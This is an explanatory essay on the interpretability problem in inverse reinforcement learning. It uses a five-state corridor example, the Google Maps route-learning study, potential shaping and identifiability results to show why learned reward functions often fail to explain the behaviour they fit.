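# Why a learned reward function does not explain behaviour by itself: the interpretability problem in inverse reinforcement learning

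## Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from a record of what an agent did, such as a taxi driver, a laboratory animal or a robot, and looks for a reward that would make the behaviour sensible. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down the reward, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Computer scientists took up the inverse problem around 2000. Economists had by then spent more than a decade on much the same problem under the name of dynamic discrete choice, as Rawat and Rust (2026) recount in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In both fields the result is a function that assigns numbers to situations, and a person may not be able to tell from those numbers what the agent was after.

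### A corridor with five states

Most work on IRL describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts: a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions the agent can take, the dynamics, a reward function and a discount factor γ. The dynamics give the probability of moving from one state to another under each action, and these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The reward function assigns a number to each state, to each state and action, or to each transition from one state to the next. Authors differ on which of these they use, but the choice matters less than one might expect. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t.

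In a small example, an agent moves along a row of five states, A to E. It has two actions, left and right, and each moves it one state, except that left at A leaves it at A. E is absorbing, meaning that the agent stays there whatever it does. Entering E gives a reward of 1, every other transition gives 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. "Always go right" is a policy for the corridor. The value function of a policy gives the discounted total reward that the agent can expect from each state onward if it follows the policy. In symbols, V(s) is the expected sum of γ^t r(s_t, a_t) over all future steps t, starting from state s. We can compute values without adding up this infinite sum, because the value of a state equals the expected reward for the next step plus γ times the expected value of the next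 state.

For "always go right", the recursion starts at the end of the corridor and works backwards. E has a value of 0 because nothing more happens there. The step from D to E gives a reward of 1, so D has a value of 1. The step from C to D gives no reward, so C has a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The values of B and A follow in the same way.

| State | Reward for left | Reward for right | Value under "always go right" |
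|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.729 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. We can check this policy by comparing the two actions in each state. At C, going right leads to D and is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, while going left leads to B and is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. Going right is also better at A, B and D, and at E the choice makes no difference.

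### The reward goes missing

An observer who can't see the two reward columns knows the layout of the corridor and the discount factor, watches the agent start at A and go right four times, and has to fill the columns in. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) define the general problem as finding the reward that best explains an agent's policy or a set of demonstrations (recorded sequences of states and actions), given an MDP without its reward. The observed agent is usually called the "expert", even when it is not especially skilled.

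The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem this way in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998): given measurements of an agent's behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's body, what reward is the agent optimising? One use he had in mind was modelling how people and animals behave, since their rewards are hard to write down in advance. The abstract of Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) names two uses: apprenticeship, where a machine learns a skill from an expert, and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising.

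In apprenticeship learning, the inferred reward goes straight into another algorithm, so nobody needs to be able to interpret it. Arora and Doshi give the example of a car merging into a crowded freeway. A designer could reward the car for matching the speed of the traffic, but would then have to balance that by trial and error against other factors, such as the gaps to the cars in front and behind. Inferring the reward from recordings of real drivers avoids this tuning. A biologist who wants to know what an animal is after, however, needs to interpret the reward, because the reward is the finding. Most of the difficulty in interpreting rewards comes from using a method that works well for apprenticeship to explain behaviour.

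### Ng and Russell's linear programme

Ng and Russell first worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal. Their condition is easiest to follow when the reward depends on the state alone, so that r is simply a list with one number per state. Let P be the table of transition probabilities when the agent does what the observer saw it do, and let P′ be the same table for some other action. The values under the observed policy are then v = (I − γP)⁻¹ r, which is the recursion from the corridor solved for all states at once (I is the identity matrix). The observed policy is optimal exactly when, for every alternative action,

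(P − P′)(I − γP)⁻¹ r ≥ 0

in every state. In words: the place where the observed action takes the agent is worth, on average, at least as much as the place where the other action would have taken it. Each such condition is linear in r, and this is what makes the problem tractable, because a computer can search a set bounded by linear inequalities very efficiently.

The inequalities do not determine a unique reward. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of them, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell with recognising in 1998 that behaviour does not determine the reward. So Ng and Russell added two preferences. The first is for rewards that make the observed action beat the next-best action by as wide a margin as possible, summed over all states, with a cap on the size of any single reward so that the margin cannot grow without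 limit. The second is for small rewards, so the programme subtracts a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute rewards, which tends to push most entries to exactly zero.

The corridor shows what these preferences do. Attach the reward to states, so that the agent collects r_E for every step it spends in E (the original corridor paid once, on entry). At D, going right beats going left if 1.9 r_E ≥ r_C + 0.9 r_D, and there is a similar inequality for each of A, B and C. Add up the four margins and the total comes to

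5.878 r_E − 0.458 r_D − 1.62 r_C − 1.8 r_B − 2 r_A.

If every reward is capped at 1 in absolute value and there is no penalty, the best choice is +1 at E and −1 everywhere else. This suggests an agent that dislikes the whole corridor and wants to leave it. With a penalty, a state's reward stays nonzero only if its coefficient is larger than λ. At λ = 1, the reward for D drops to zero while A, B and C keep their −1. At λ = 3, only E has a nonzero reward, which suggests an agent that likes E and is indifferent to the other states. From λ = 5.878 upward, every reward is zero. "Always go right" is optimal under all of these rewards. The behaviour is therefore consistent with both descriptions of the agent, and the observer picked between them by choosing λ.

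The method works well computationally. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) rewrote it for a standard solver and tested it on a 16 × 16 grid with five actions and a 10% chance of a random move per step. With λ = 2, the solver took 1.65 seconds. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, and the best policy under it agreed with the true policy in 94% of states. A similarity of 1 would mean the rewards were the same up to scale, and a random reward would score about 0. The constraints force the observed policy to be optimal under the recovered reward, so the other 6% are presumably states where that reward leaves two actions tied or nearly tied.

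The method's weakness is its assumption that the agent behaves optimally for one fixed reward. If an animal in an experiment pursues one goal and then another, its actions contradict each other when taken together, and Zhu and colleagues warn that the programme is then likely to return a reward of zero everywhere. They propose splitting the recording where the goal changes and fitting a separate reward to each segment, which requires knowing when the goal changes.

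Ng and Russell also dealt with the common case in which the observer has only recorded trajectories, not the full policy. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a plain-language introduction from 2018, describes their algorithm. It starts with a random reward and a random policy. It then solves a linear programme for a new reward under which the expert's recorded trajectories do better than every policy generated so far, computes a good policy for that reward, adds that policy to the set and repeats the process.

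### Agents that are only mostly right

Real demonstrators make mistakes, and a single wrong turn violates the condition that every action was optimal. Maximum-entropy IRL replaces that condition with a probability. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) modelled an agent that follows a given path with probability proportional to e raised to the path's total reward. When each action has only one possible outcome, two paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path with one unit more reward is about 2.7 times as likely. The agent chooses better actions more often, but every action has some chance of being chosen. The name comes from the argument for this formula. Among all distributions over paths that match the demonstrations' averages on measured features, such as miles of interstate and number of left turns, this one has the greatest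 entropy, so it adds no preference beyond what is needed to match those averages. Fitting the model means adjusting the reward to make the recorded behaviour as probable as possible.

Economists derived the same formula for the probability of an action by a different route, and they interpret it differently. Rawat and Rust explain that in the economists' models, the agent always takes the action that is best for it, but its choices look random because the observer cannot see some of the considerations it acts on. In the IRL version, the agent values randomness itself. The formula fits both explanations, so a good fit does not establish which one explains the agent's behaviour.

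Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whom they tracked by GPS for twelve weeks and more than 100,000 miles. They treated each of over 300,000 road segments as a state. On trips held back from the fitting, the most likely route under the model shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that always predicted the fastest route. Rawat and Rust report that Barnes and colleagues (2024), working with Google Maps, later fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of route recommendations by 16 to 24%. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published application of the approach. The maximum-entropy model is still being applied to new problems. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to study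 payment fraud.

### The promise

Ng and Russell, as quoted in The Gradient, favoured inferring the reward over copying the behaviour directly because the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Arora and Doshi explain why it transfers. A small change in the environment, such as a little more noise in how actions turn out, can make a learned policy useless, while the reward still applies and the agent only has to plan again. Suppose the two actions in the corridor swap effects. An agent that has only learned to choose "right" now stays at A forever, while an agent that has learned the reward of 1 for entering E can plan the new route immediately.

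Economists use preferences inferred from behaviour to forecast the effects of policies that nobody has tried. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, with so little variation that it is hard to predict the effect of a lower tax from past behaviour alone. In an example that Rawat and Rust describe, Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated Danish car owners' preferences and then simulated how they would respond to other taxes. In the simulations, lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel left most citizens better off, raised more revenue and cut emissions. The accuracy of such forecasts depends on how accurate the estimated preferences are.

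Later theoretical results give less reason to expect a learned reward to transfer to new environments. Because many rewards fit the same behaviour, the one an algorithm returns need not lead to the right behaviour elsewhere. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved for a wide class of models of behaviour that transfer to different dynamics is not guaranteed, even when the new dynamics are close to the old. Transfer can be guaranteed under extra conditions. One set of conditions, in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), includes having at least two experts who pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lets the learner choose the environments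 in which the expert demonstrates the task. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) says that a reward gives deeper insight into a task than a policy does "in certain cases", which seems about right.

The claim that a reward is succinct has held up less well, though fewer people have remarked on it. Even in the corridor, the reward is no shorter than the policy, since "go right" is as brief as "get to E". The taxi drivers' reward had 22 weights, one for each measured characteristic of a road. Ziebart and colleagues could convert these weights into seconds of driving time, so a reader can see how many seconds a hard left turn is equivalent to. The Google Maps reward has 360 million parameters, which no one can read that way, yet it does what its makers wanted.

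A reward function can therefore meet every criterion used in IRL and still not help a person understand the agent. It is unclear why a function that reproduces the behaviour so often fails to explain it, or what a shorter description would have to contain before someone could use it, for example to predict what the agent will do in a building it has never entered. It is also unclear how hard such a description is to produce. Inferring the reward took less than two seconds for a grid of 256 states. Summarising it may take little further work, or may require as much knowledge of the agent and its world as finding the reward did, in which case IRL is only the first half of the work.

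## Why a table of rewards explains little, and what a summary must add

The corridor's reward table has ten entries, and a reader can see at a glance that nine are zero. Tables for realistic tasks are much harder to understand because they are too long to read, their entries lack meaningful names, readers have to do the planning themselves, and many different tables fit the same behaviour. A summary has to address each of these problems.

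### A billion entries

Suppose a robot patrols an office building with thirty doors, and the only thing that varies is which doors are locked. The building then has 2^30, or 1,073,741,824, states. Reading the reward table at one entry per second, without stopping, would take 34 years. A table with a separate entry for each action would take several times longer.

The reward may still be simple. If the robot gets 1 whenever the front door is locked and 0 otherwise, half of the billion entries are 1 and half are 0, and that one rule describes them all. A reader who sampled a few hundred entries might never notice the rule. A summary must therefore be short enough for a person to read and remember, which is only possible if the reward has a pattern like this.

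For a long time, tables of this size were also too big to compute. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces via Function Approximation* (2017) describes most methods of the time as infeasible for large applications because they had to solve a reinforcement learning problem at every step of fitting the reward. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024), first posted in 2023, overcame this limitation. It treated each road segment as a state, giving about 200 million states, and each permitted move from one segment to the next as an edge. Training the final worldwide model on the 110 million recorded routes took 1.4 GPU-years, the equivalent of one graphics processor running for 1.4 years.

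Their algorithm, receding horizon inverse planning (RHIP), saves time by modelling drivers in detail only close to the recorded route. For a fixed number of steps, it gives every possible path a probability, as maximum-entropy IRL does. Beyond that horizon, it assumes the driver takes the best path, which a standard shortest-path search finds quickly. With a horizon of ten steps, RHIP produced the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum-entropy IRL.

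The team tried several forms of reward. The linear model puts a weight on each recorded property of a road, such as predicted travel time, surface and speed limit. A neural network combines such properties in more complicated ways. The per-edge model gives every edge in the road graph its own reward and penalises the absolute values of these rewards, as Ng and Russell did. All the models started from Google's existing hand-tuned costs.

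| Reward model | Parameters, whole world | Driving routes matched exactly, nine metropolitan areas |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 3,900 | 45.5% |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% |
| One number per edge | 360 million | 49.3% |
| Neural network plus one number per edge | about 360 million | 50.3% |

The table's parameter counts are for worldwide models, but its accuracies come from nine areas where the team compared methods, because training on the whole world took so much computation. We therefore can't use the table to work out how much accuracy each extra parameter adds. The models with a number for every edge did best, but reading those numbers at one per second would take more than eleven years. The hand-tuned costs matched 42.7% of routes in the same nine areas, so even the linear model was an improvement.

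More recent work has produced rewards that are no easier to read through. *Analyzing sequential activity and travel decisions with interpretable deep inverse reinforcement learning* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models the daily schedules of 21,936 people in Singapore. Its state has five variables: the time of day in 15-minute steps, the current activity, how long it has lasted, the number of activities so far, and the time since the person left home. These give more than 400 million combinations, though many are impossible, such as an activity that has lasted longer than the day. The survey contains 96 decisions per person, or about 2.1 million, so more than 99% of all these combinations never occur in it, but the neural network still assigns them rewards. Rawat and Rust also describe work by Lee and colleagues (2026) on readers of serialised stories, in which the state includes the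 text of the chapters, and nobody could write out a table of all possible chapters.

### A gate in Nottingham

A short table can also be unreadable if its labels mean nothing to the reader. An IRL algorithm uses information about which states lead to which, but not about what the states represent. If someone shuffled the letters A to E in the corridor, the algorithm would give each state the same reward under its new letter. A person who knows the building has to supply the fact that E is, say, the exit.

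The Google Maps study gives an example from Nottingham, where Google's map data wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate. The existing costs therefore penalised the road, and Google Maps sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The gate is almost never closed, and many drivers used the road anyway. The per-edge model made their routes probable by putting a large positive reward on the gated segment, and that reward exposed the error.

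The table lists only an identifier and a number for each piece of road, so it does not show the gate. In *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (2023), Barnes recommends looking at segments where the learned reward differs most from the old costs. Someone then has to examine the place to find the reason. Barnes and colleagues give two more examples, which they chose for the size of their entries. In Spokane, the map showed a segment with a large negative reward as drivable, but flexible posts stood in the way. In Syracuse, the road closes only occasionally, and the detour ran through back streets and car parks.

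Reading single entries is evidently a good way to find mistakes in a map, but a poor way to find out what drivers want. In Nottingham, the positive entry for passing a gate offsets a penalty that should not have been there, and doesn't mean that drivers enjoy passing it. The total reward for a road can never rise above zero in these models. In Spokane, the negative entry reflects the fact that drivers could not get through, rather than a strong dislike. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, argue that modellers should remove impossible moves from the list of available actions, because a finite penalty leaves them available. Ordinary preferences, such as how many minutes a driver would give up to avoid a narrow lane, would be spread thinly over millions of entries, so looking for the largest entries would miss them.

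Even when the map is correct, the meaning of an entry is uncertain. Tran and colleagues describe a traveller who avoids a toll road on the way to work. The traveller may be sensitive to the price, have a child to drop at school by a deadline, lack a vehicle, or not know about the road. Traffic may have caused the detour, or the GPS record may have a gap. An unrestricted reward function can fit all six explanations. They add that the routes in the Google study need not reveal what the population prefers, because the trips came from people who had navigation switched on, so a platform helped to select the routes. Barnes and colleagues themselves expect that some of their learned rewards do not reflect users' true preferences, even though they cleaned the data carefully.

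A summary must therefore use terms that its reader already understands, and those terms must match what the reward depends on. The accuracies above suggest that Google's list of road properties left a good deal out. Replacing the linear model with a neural network raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, while giving each edge its own number raised it by 3.7. Most of what the linear model missed probably concerned particular roads, like the gated one, rather than how the listed properties combine. "A gate that stays open" is a clear term, but a person had to supply it, using knowledge that was not needed to fit the reward.

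A plausible description of a learned reward can also be wrong. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, found that learned rewards often relied on accidental aspects of the environment. A reward that appears to track "reaching the goal" might instead track something that accompanies the goal in the training environment, and the description would then be wrong wherever the two don't occur together. Plain names for the inputs don't remove this difficulty. All five variables in the Singapore study have them, yet Liang and colleagues still describe the knowledge inside their networks as unclear.

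### From rewards to actions

The agent acts on total reward, which can be hard to guess from the individual entries. Suppose the agent gets an extra 0.08 each time it goes left at A, where it stays put. This is small compared with the reward of 1 for entering E, but an agent that keeps going left at A receives it at every step, for a total of 0.08 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.8. Walking from A to E is worth only 0.729. An agent that starts at A will therefore never leave, while one that starts at B will go straight to E. The summary "It wants to get to E" omits the 0.08 entry, so a reader would wrongly expect an agent at A to leave.

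People trained in reinforcement learning make similar mistakes. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 of them, mostly graduate students, to write a reward for an agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and the aim was to keep it from being hungry for as many steps as possible. The reward had only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, but 53% of participants wrote one that failed to produce the intended behaviour in every layout of the grid.

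One participant assigned a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. These numbers reasonably reflect how pleasant each state is, except perhaps for the order of the middle two. But they make it best for the agent to stand at the water and drink forever, because that earns a steady 0.3, while going to the food risks becoming thirsty on the way. Most participants chose their numbers by judging how good each state was, and only 30% remarked on how rewards accumulate.

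The same four numbers can also lead to different behaviour when the distances change. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards produced the right behaviour, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. The participants were writing rewards under time pressure, and someone reading a finished reward might do better. But the participants had only four numbers, each with a plain name, while a reader of the Google table has 360 million unnamed ones.

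A summary must let its reader predict what the agent will do, which limits how much it can leave out. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* gives a formal test for simplified rewards. A simplification may treat two policies as equally good when the original reward ranks one higher, but it must never reverse their order. Natural ways of simplifying a reward often fail this test. Dropping the 0.08 from the corridor example fails because, for an agent starting at A, the original reward ranks staying above leaving and the simplified reward reverses that order.

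Google's servers compute the reward of every road segment once and store the results, and a search algorithm then finds the best route for each request. One reward table serves all 200 million destinations, whereas a policy table would need a separate set of entries for each. This saves a great deal of storage and computation, but a person trying to predict a route from the reward table would have to do the search in their head.

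Liang and colleagues added up the rewards over each person's day, so that a reader can compare whole schedules as well as single steps. They also trained a simple choice model with readable coefficients to copy their neural policy. In simulated days, the copy gave the right activity in 77.5% of time steps, compared with 80.4% for the neural policy. Tran and colleagues point out that such a faithful copy describes the learned policy and not necessarily what people value. The copy may be enough to predict ordinary days in Singapore, but to predict what people would do if working hours changed, a planner would need to know what they were trying to achieve.

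### Many tables for one behaviour

One behaviour can fit very different descriptions of the agent, as in the corridor example. "Always go right" is also optimal if every move to the left has a reward of -1 and every other move has a reward of 0. A reader of that table would conclude that the agent dislikes going left. They would predict its behaviour correctly with E in its current place, but wrongly if E were moved to the other end of the corridor.

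Individual entries can be arbitrary even when the goal is clear. Suppose three road segments follow one another with no junction between them, so that every through route uses all three. A reward of −6 on the middle segment and 0 on the other two then leads to the same choice of route as −2 on each. Penalising absolute values during fitting does not distinguish the two versions, since the absolute values sum to 6 in both. Before fitting the reward, Barnes and colleagues merge segments that have only one exit, which deals with this simple case. Potential shaping is more general. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each transition, for any function Φ of the state, and can change almost every entry without changing the optimal policies. A single large entry may therefore be an accident of the fitting procedure.

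The freedom to choose among equivalent rewards can be useful. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, converted rewards into simpler equivalents before displaying them, and found that the results were often much easier to understand. But a summary must not depend on an arbitrary choice among the rewards that fit, or two people who start from equivalent tables could give different accounts of the same agent.

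Taken literally, this requirement is too strict. The rewards that fit the corridor behaviour have nothing in common except that they all make going right optimal, so a summary restricted to what they share would only restate the policy and could not help anyone predict what the agent will do in a new building. To support such predictions, whoever writes the summary has to prefer some of the fitting rewards to others for reasons that the recorded behaviour does not supply, and should state those reasons. Tran and colleagues ask for something close to this in transport research. They say modellers should report which differences between rewards the data can establish, fix the scale and shaping conventions, and test whether the reward stays the same from one environment to another.

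## How much of the reward the behaviour determines

It helps to know how many rewards fit a behaviour before choosing among them. The zero reward from the first section always fits, because it makes every policy optimal. A reward of 5 for every step also fits, because every policy in the corridor then earns 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50. These two rewards obviously make all policies equally good, but other rewards do so in ways that are much harder to see.

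### Shaping the corridor

To see why potential shaping is harmless, recall that it adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each transition, for any potential Φ. Follow an agent through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the discounted extras:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the later terms cancel in the same way. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent can't change the state it starts from. Shaping therefore shifts the value of every policy from a given state by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

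If states A to E have the arbitrary potentials 4, −1, 3, 0 and 0, the reward for moving from B to A, for example, changes from 0 to 0.9 × 4 − (−1) = 4.6.

| State | Potential | Shaped reward for left | Shaped reward for right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −0.4 | −4.9 |
| B | −1 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| C | 3 | −3.9 | −3 |
| D | 0 | 2.7 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who saw only this table would probably conclude that the agent loves going left from B and cares little about E, since entering E pays 1 and turning back at D pays 2.7. At B, left pays more at once than right. Yet right is still optimal there:

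- Right all the way: 3.7 + 0.9 × (−3) + 0.81 × 1 = 1.81.
- Left once, then right all the way: 4.6 + 0.9 × (−4.9) + 0.81 × 3.7 + 0.729 × (−3) + 0.6561 × 1 ≈ 1.66.

In the original corridor, the same two plans are worth 0.81 and about 0.66. Both values are now 1 higher because B has a potential of −1, so the gap between them is unchanged.

If we apply these potentials to the zero reward instead, we get the same table, except that the reward for entering E is 0 rather than 1. So nine of the ten entries are the same whether the original reward was for reaching E or was zero everywhere.

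In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that shaping the reward or multiplying it by a positive number preserves the optimal policies. They also proved that any other change can make the agent behave suboptimally, unless we assume more about the MDP. The bonus of 0.08 for going left at A, which trapped the agent in the previous section, is one of these other changes. A potential of −0.8 at A would also add 0.08 to that move, but it would add 0.8 to the move from A to B and subtract 0.72 from the move back, so the agent would still leave A.

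For a single known environment, changes other than shaping can also leave the optimal policies unchanged. For example, a penalty of 100 for going left at A is not shaping, but "always go right" remains optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) derives the full set of changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies.

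Shaping can also produce the wrong behaviour when the environment changes, if the shaped rewards are stored by action. Suppose a wall now separates A and B, so that going left at B leaves the agent at B. Under the original reward, the agent still goes right. But a planner that looks up "left at B" in the shaped table finds a reward of 4.6 per step, for a total of 46, so it keeps choosing left and the agent never leaves B. The theorem still holds, because it concerns rewards for transitions, and the table lists rewards for actions. The shaped reward for the new transition from B to B is 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1, for a total of 1, compared with 1.81 for going right.

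### A formula for every reward that fits

The maximum-entropy agent usually takes good actions but sometimes takes poor ones, so we can learn more about the reward from its behaviour than from an optimal agent's. If it goes right nine times as often as left, we learn that right is better and by how much. Its behaviour still leaves much of the reward undetermined, and a short derivation shows exactly how much.

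Write Q(s,a) for the reward of an action plus the discounted value of what follows: Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)], where E[V(s′)] is the average value of the next state. V here is a "soft" value, which includes a bonus for randomness as well as the rewards. The agent takes each action with probability π(a|s) = e^(Q(s,a) − V(s)), and V(s) is whatever number makes these probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

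r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

An observer with enough recordings knows π and the dynamics, but not V. Cao and colleagues proved that V can be any function of the state. For each choice of V, exactly one reward makes an agent behave as observed and have V as its values. They also give a count that makes this plausible. With n states and k actions, the reward table has n × k entries. The policy fixes only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so n numbers remain free. In the corridor, the reward table has ten entries, the policy fixes five independent probabilities, and five numbers remain free. The last two terms of the formula are potential shaping with Φ = −V, averaged over the next state, so every reward that fits is a shaped version of log π.

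For an agent that goes right with probability 0.9 in each of the states A to D, one choice for V is zero everywhere. Another is the list of values from the first section: 0.729, 0.81, 0.9, 1 and 0.

| State | Left, V = 0 | Right, V = 0 | Left, V from the first section | Right, V from the first section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.30 | −0.11 | −2.23 | −0.11 |
| B | −2.30 | −0.11 | −2.15 | −0.11 |
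| C | −2.30 | −0.11 | −2.13 | −0.11 |
| D | −2.30 | −0.11 | −2.11 | 0.89 |

With V = 0, the table describes an agent that dislikes going left and has no destination. With the other choice of V, the reward for entering E is exactly 1 higher than for the other moves to the right, so E looks like a goal. Both rewards produce exactly the same action probabilities.

The reward with V = 0 is the logarithm of the policy. It restates the behaviour in other notation, so it is no easier to interpret than the policy. An agent with this reward never needs to look ahead, because every state has the same value. Rawat and Rust call log π the "trivial estimator", since it fits perfectly and requires no inference about what the agent wants.

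In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that, in a standard form of maximum-entropy IRL, searching over rewards of the form log π is the same optimisation problem as fitting a policy directly to the recordings, even with finite data. The learned reward therefore adds nothing to the fitted policy unless the allowed rewards are restricted, for instance to weighted sums of known features. With that restriction, they prove that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded trajectories. Their measure of error counts a mistake in the weights only as far as it affects the fit, so more recordings improve the estimate only of what the behaviour determines. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses least squares as a convention for choosing one of the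 rewards that fit, and proves how accurately a finite amount of data recovers it.

### Whether a reward is simpler than a policy

Many researchers still start from Ng and Russell's claim, quoted in the first section, that a reward is more succinct than a policy. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, call it the premise behind IRL. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, are sceptical about inferring rewards but accept that the reward is usually much more succinct, especially in tasks that involve planning.

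For example, consider a driver who always heads for the station in a city with a grid of 10,000 junctions. A policy has to specify a turn at every junction, while the reward only has to specify the junction where the station is. If a street closes, many of the turns change, but the reward stays the same because the station hasn't moved.

Every policy is optimal for some reward. For example, a reward of 1 for each action the policy prescribes and 0 for any other makes the policy optimal, because following it earns the highest possible reward at every step. This reward is as complicated as the policy, and for most policies no reward has a much shorter description. With 10,000 junctions and four directions at each, there are 4^10,000 = 2^20,000 possible policies. Fewer than 2^19,990 rewards have a description shorter than 19,990 bits, and a given planning method turns each reward into one policy.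 These rewards can therefore produce fewer than one in a thousand of the policies. The rest need a reward whose description is about as long as the full list of turns.

A short reward therefore exists only when the behaviour has the right kind of structure, and we learn something about the agent when we find one. IRL does not guarantee a short reward. In the closed form, the reward table has one more free number per state than the policy.

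Giving the reward instead of the policy also shortens the description less than the map example suggests. "The station" stands for 10,000 turns only if the reader has the map and can find the quickest route, and for that reader "take the quickest route to the station" describes the policy just as briefly. More generally, given the map, any policy that a reward produces can be described by that reward plus a fixed planning program, so the shortest description of the policy is at most slightly longer than the shortest such reward. A reward is often much shorter than a policy written out entry by entry, but never much shorter than the policy's shortest description. A good reward can also be used to predict the route on the day the street closes, but that prediction depends on the free numbers that the behaviour left open.

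Shehab and colleagues study agents whose rewards may change over time, so the formula has a free number for every state at every time step. They look for a simple reward. Among all the rewards that fit, their algorithm finds one that changes as few times as possible. They prove that it does so exactly and in reasonable computing time, although problems of this type are hard in general. The method works because it assumes a maximum-entropy agent. Mindermann and Armstrong ask what happens without such an assumption.

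### An agent of unknown rationality

People plan badly in systematic ways, so their behaviour reflects both what they want and how they go about getting it. Mindermann and Armstrong model the second part as a "planner", a rule that takes in a reward and puts out a policy. A planner can be perfectly rational, short-sighted or perverse. An observer who sees only the policy has to infer both the planner and the reward. The following pairs all produce "always go right" in the corridor:

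| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and goes right | 0 everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for every move right, 0 for left |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for every move right, 0 for left |
| Plans ahead and picks the best plan | 1 for entering E |
| Plans ahead and picks the worst plan | −1 for entering E |

Mindermann and Armstrong first show that behaviour alone puts no restriction on the reward. For any policy and any reward, some planner maps the reward to the policy, since a planner can ignore the reward it is given. Using a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, they also show that this is a problem for a machine that tries to help someone. Whatever the machine does, some reward that fits the person's behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

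Results like this usually matter less once we prefer simple explanations, but the paper's second result is that simplicity doesn't favour the pair that plans ahead to reach E over the contrived ones. Simplicity here means low Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing. A short extra instruction is enough to turn any fitting pair into a program for the policy, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. The first three pairs in the table consist of the policy plus a few lines of code, so they are about as simple as a fitting pair can be. Flipping the signs of both planner and reward also adds almost nothing to the program's length, so an agent that wants E and plans well is about as simple as one that dreads E and plans as badly as possible.

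Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that the pair we would consider reasonable for a human being is more complicated than the contrived ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. A reasonable pair has to record how large each human bias is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human planning would need to include such details, and people from different cultures disagree about which behaviour is rational. The argument is plausible but informal, and they present its conclusion as a conjecture. Their main point doesn't depend on it, because simplicity already fails to separate a reward from its opposite.

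A more technical weakness is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. The theorem holds up to a constant, which is small only in what the paper calls a reasonable language. The result matters for behaviour as complicated as a person's, but we learn little from it about the corridor, where the few extra lines of code allowed by the constant are longer than the whole policy, "go right".

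### Assuming a planner

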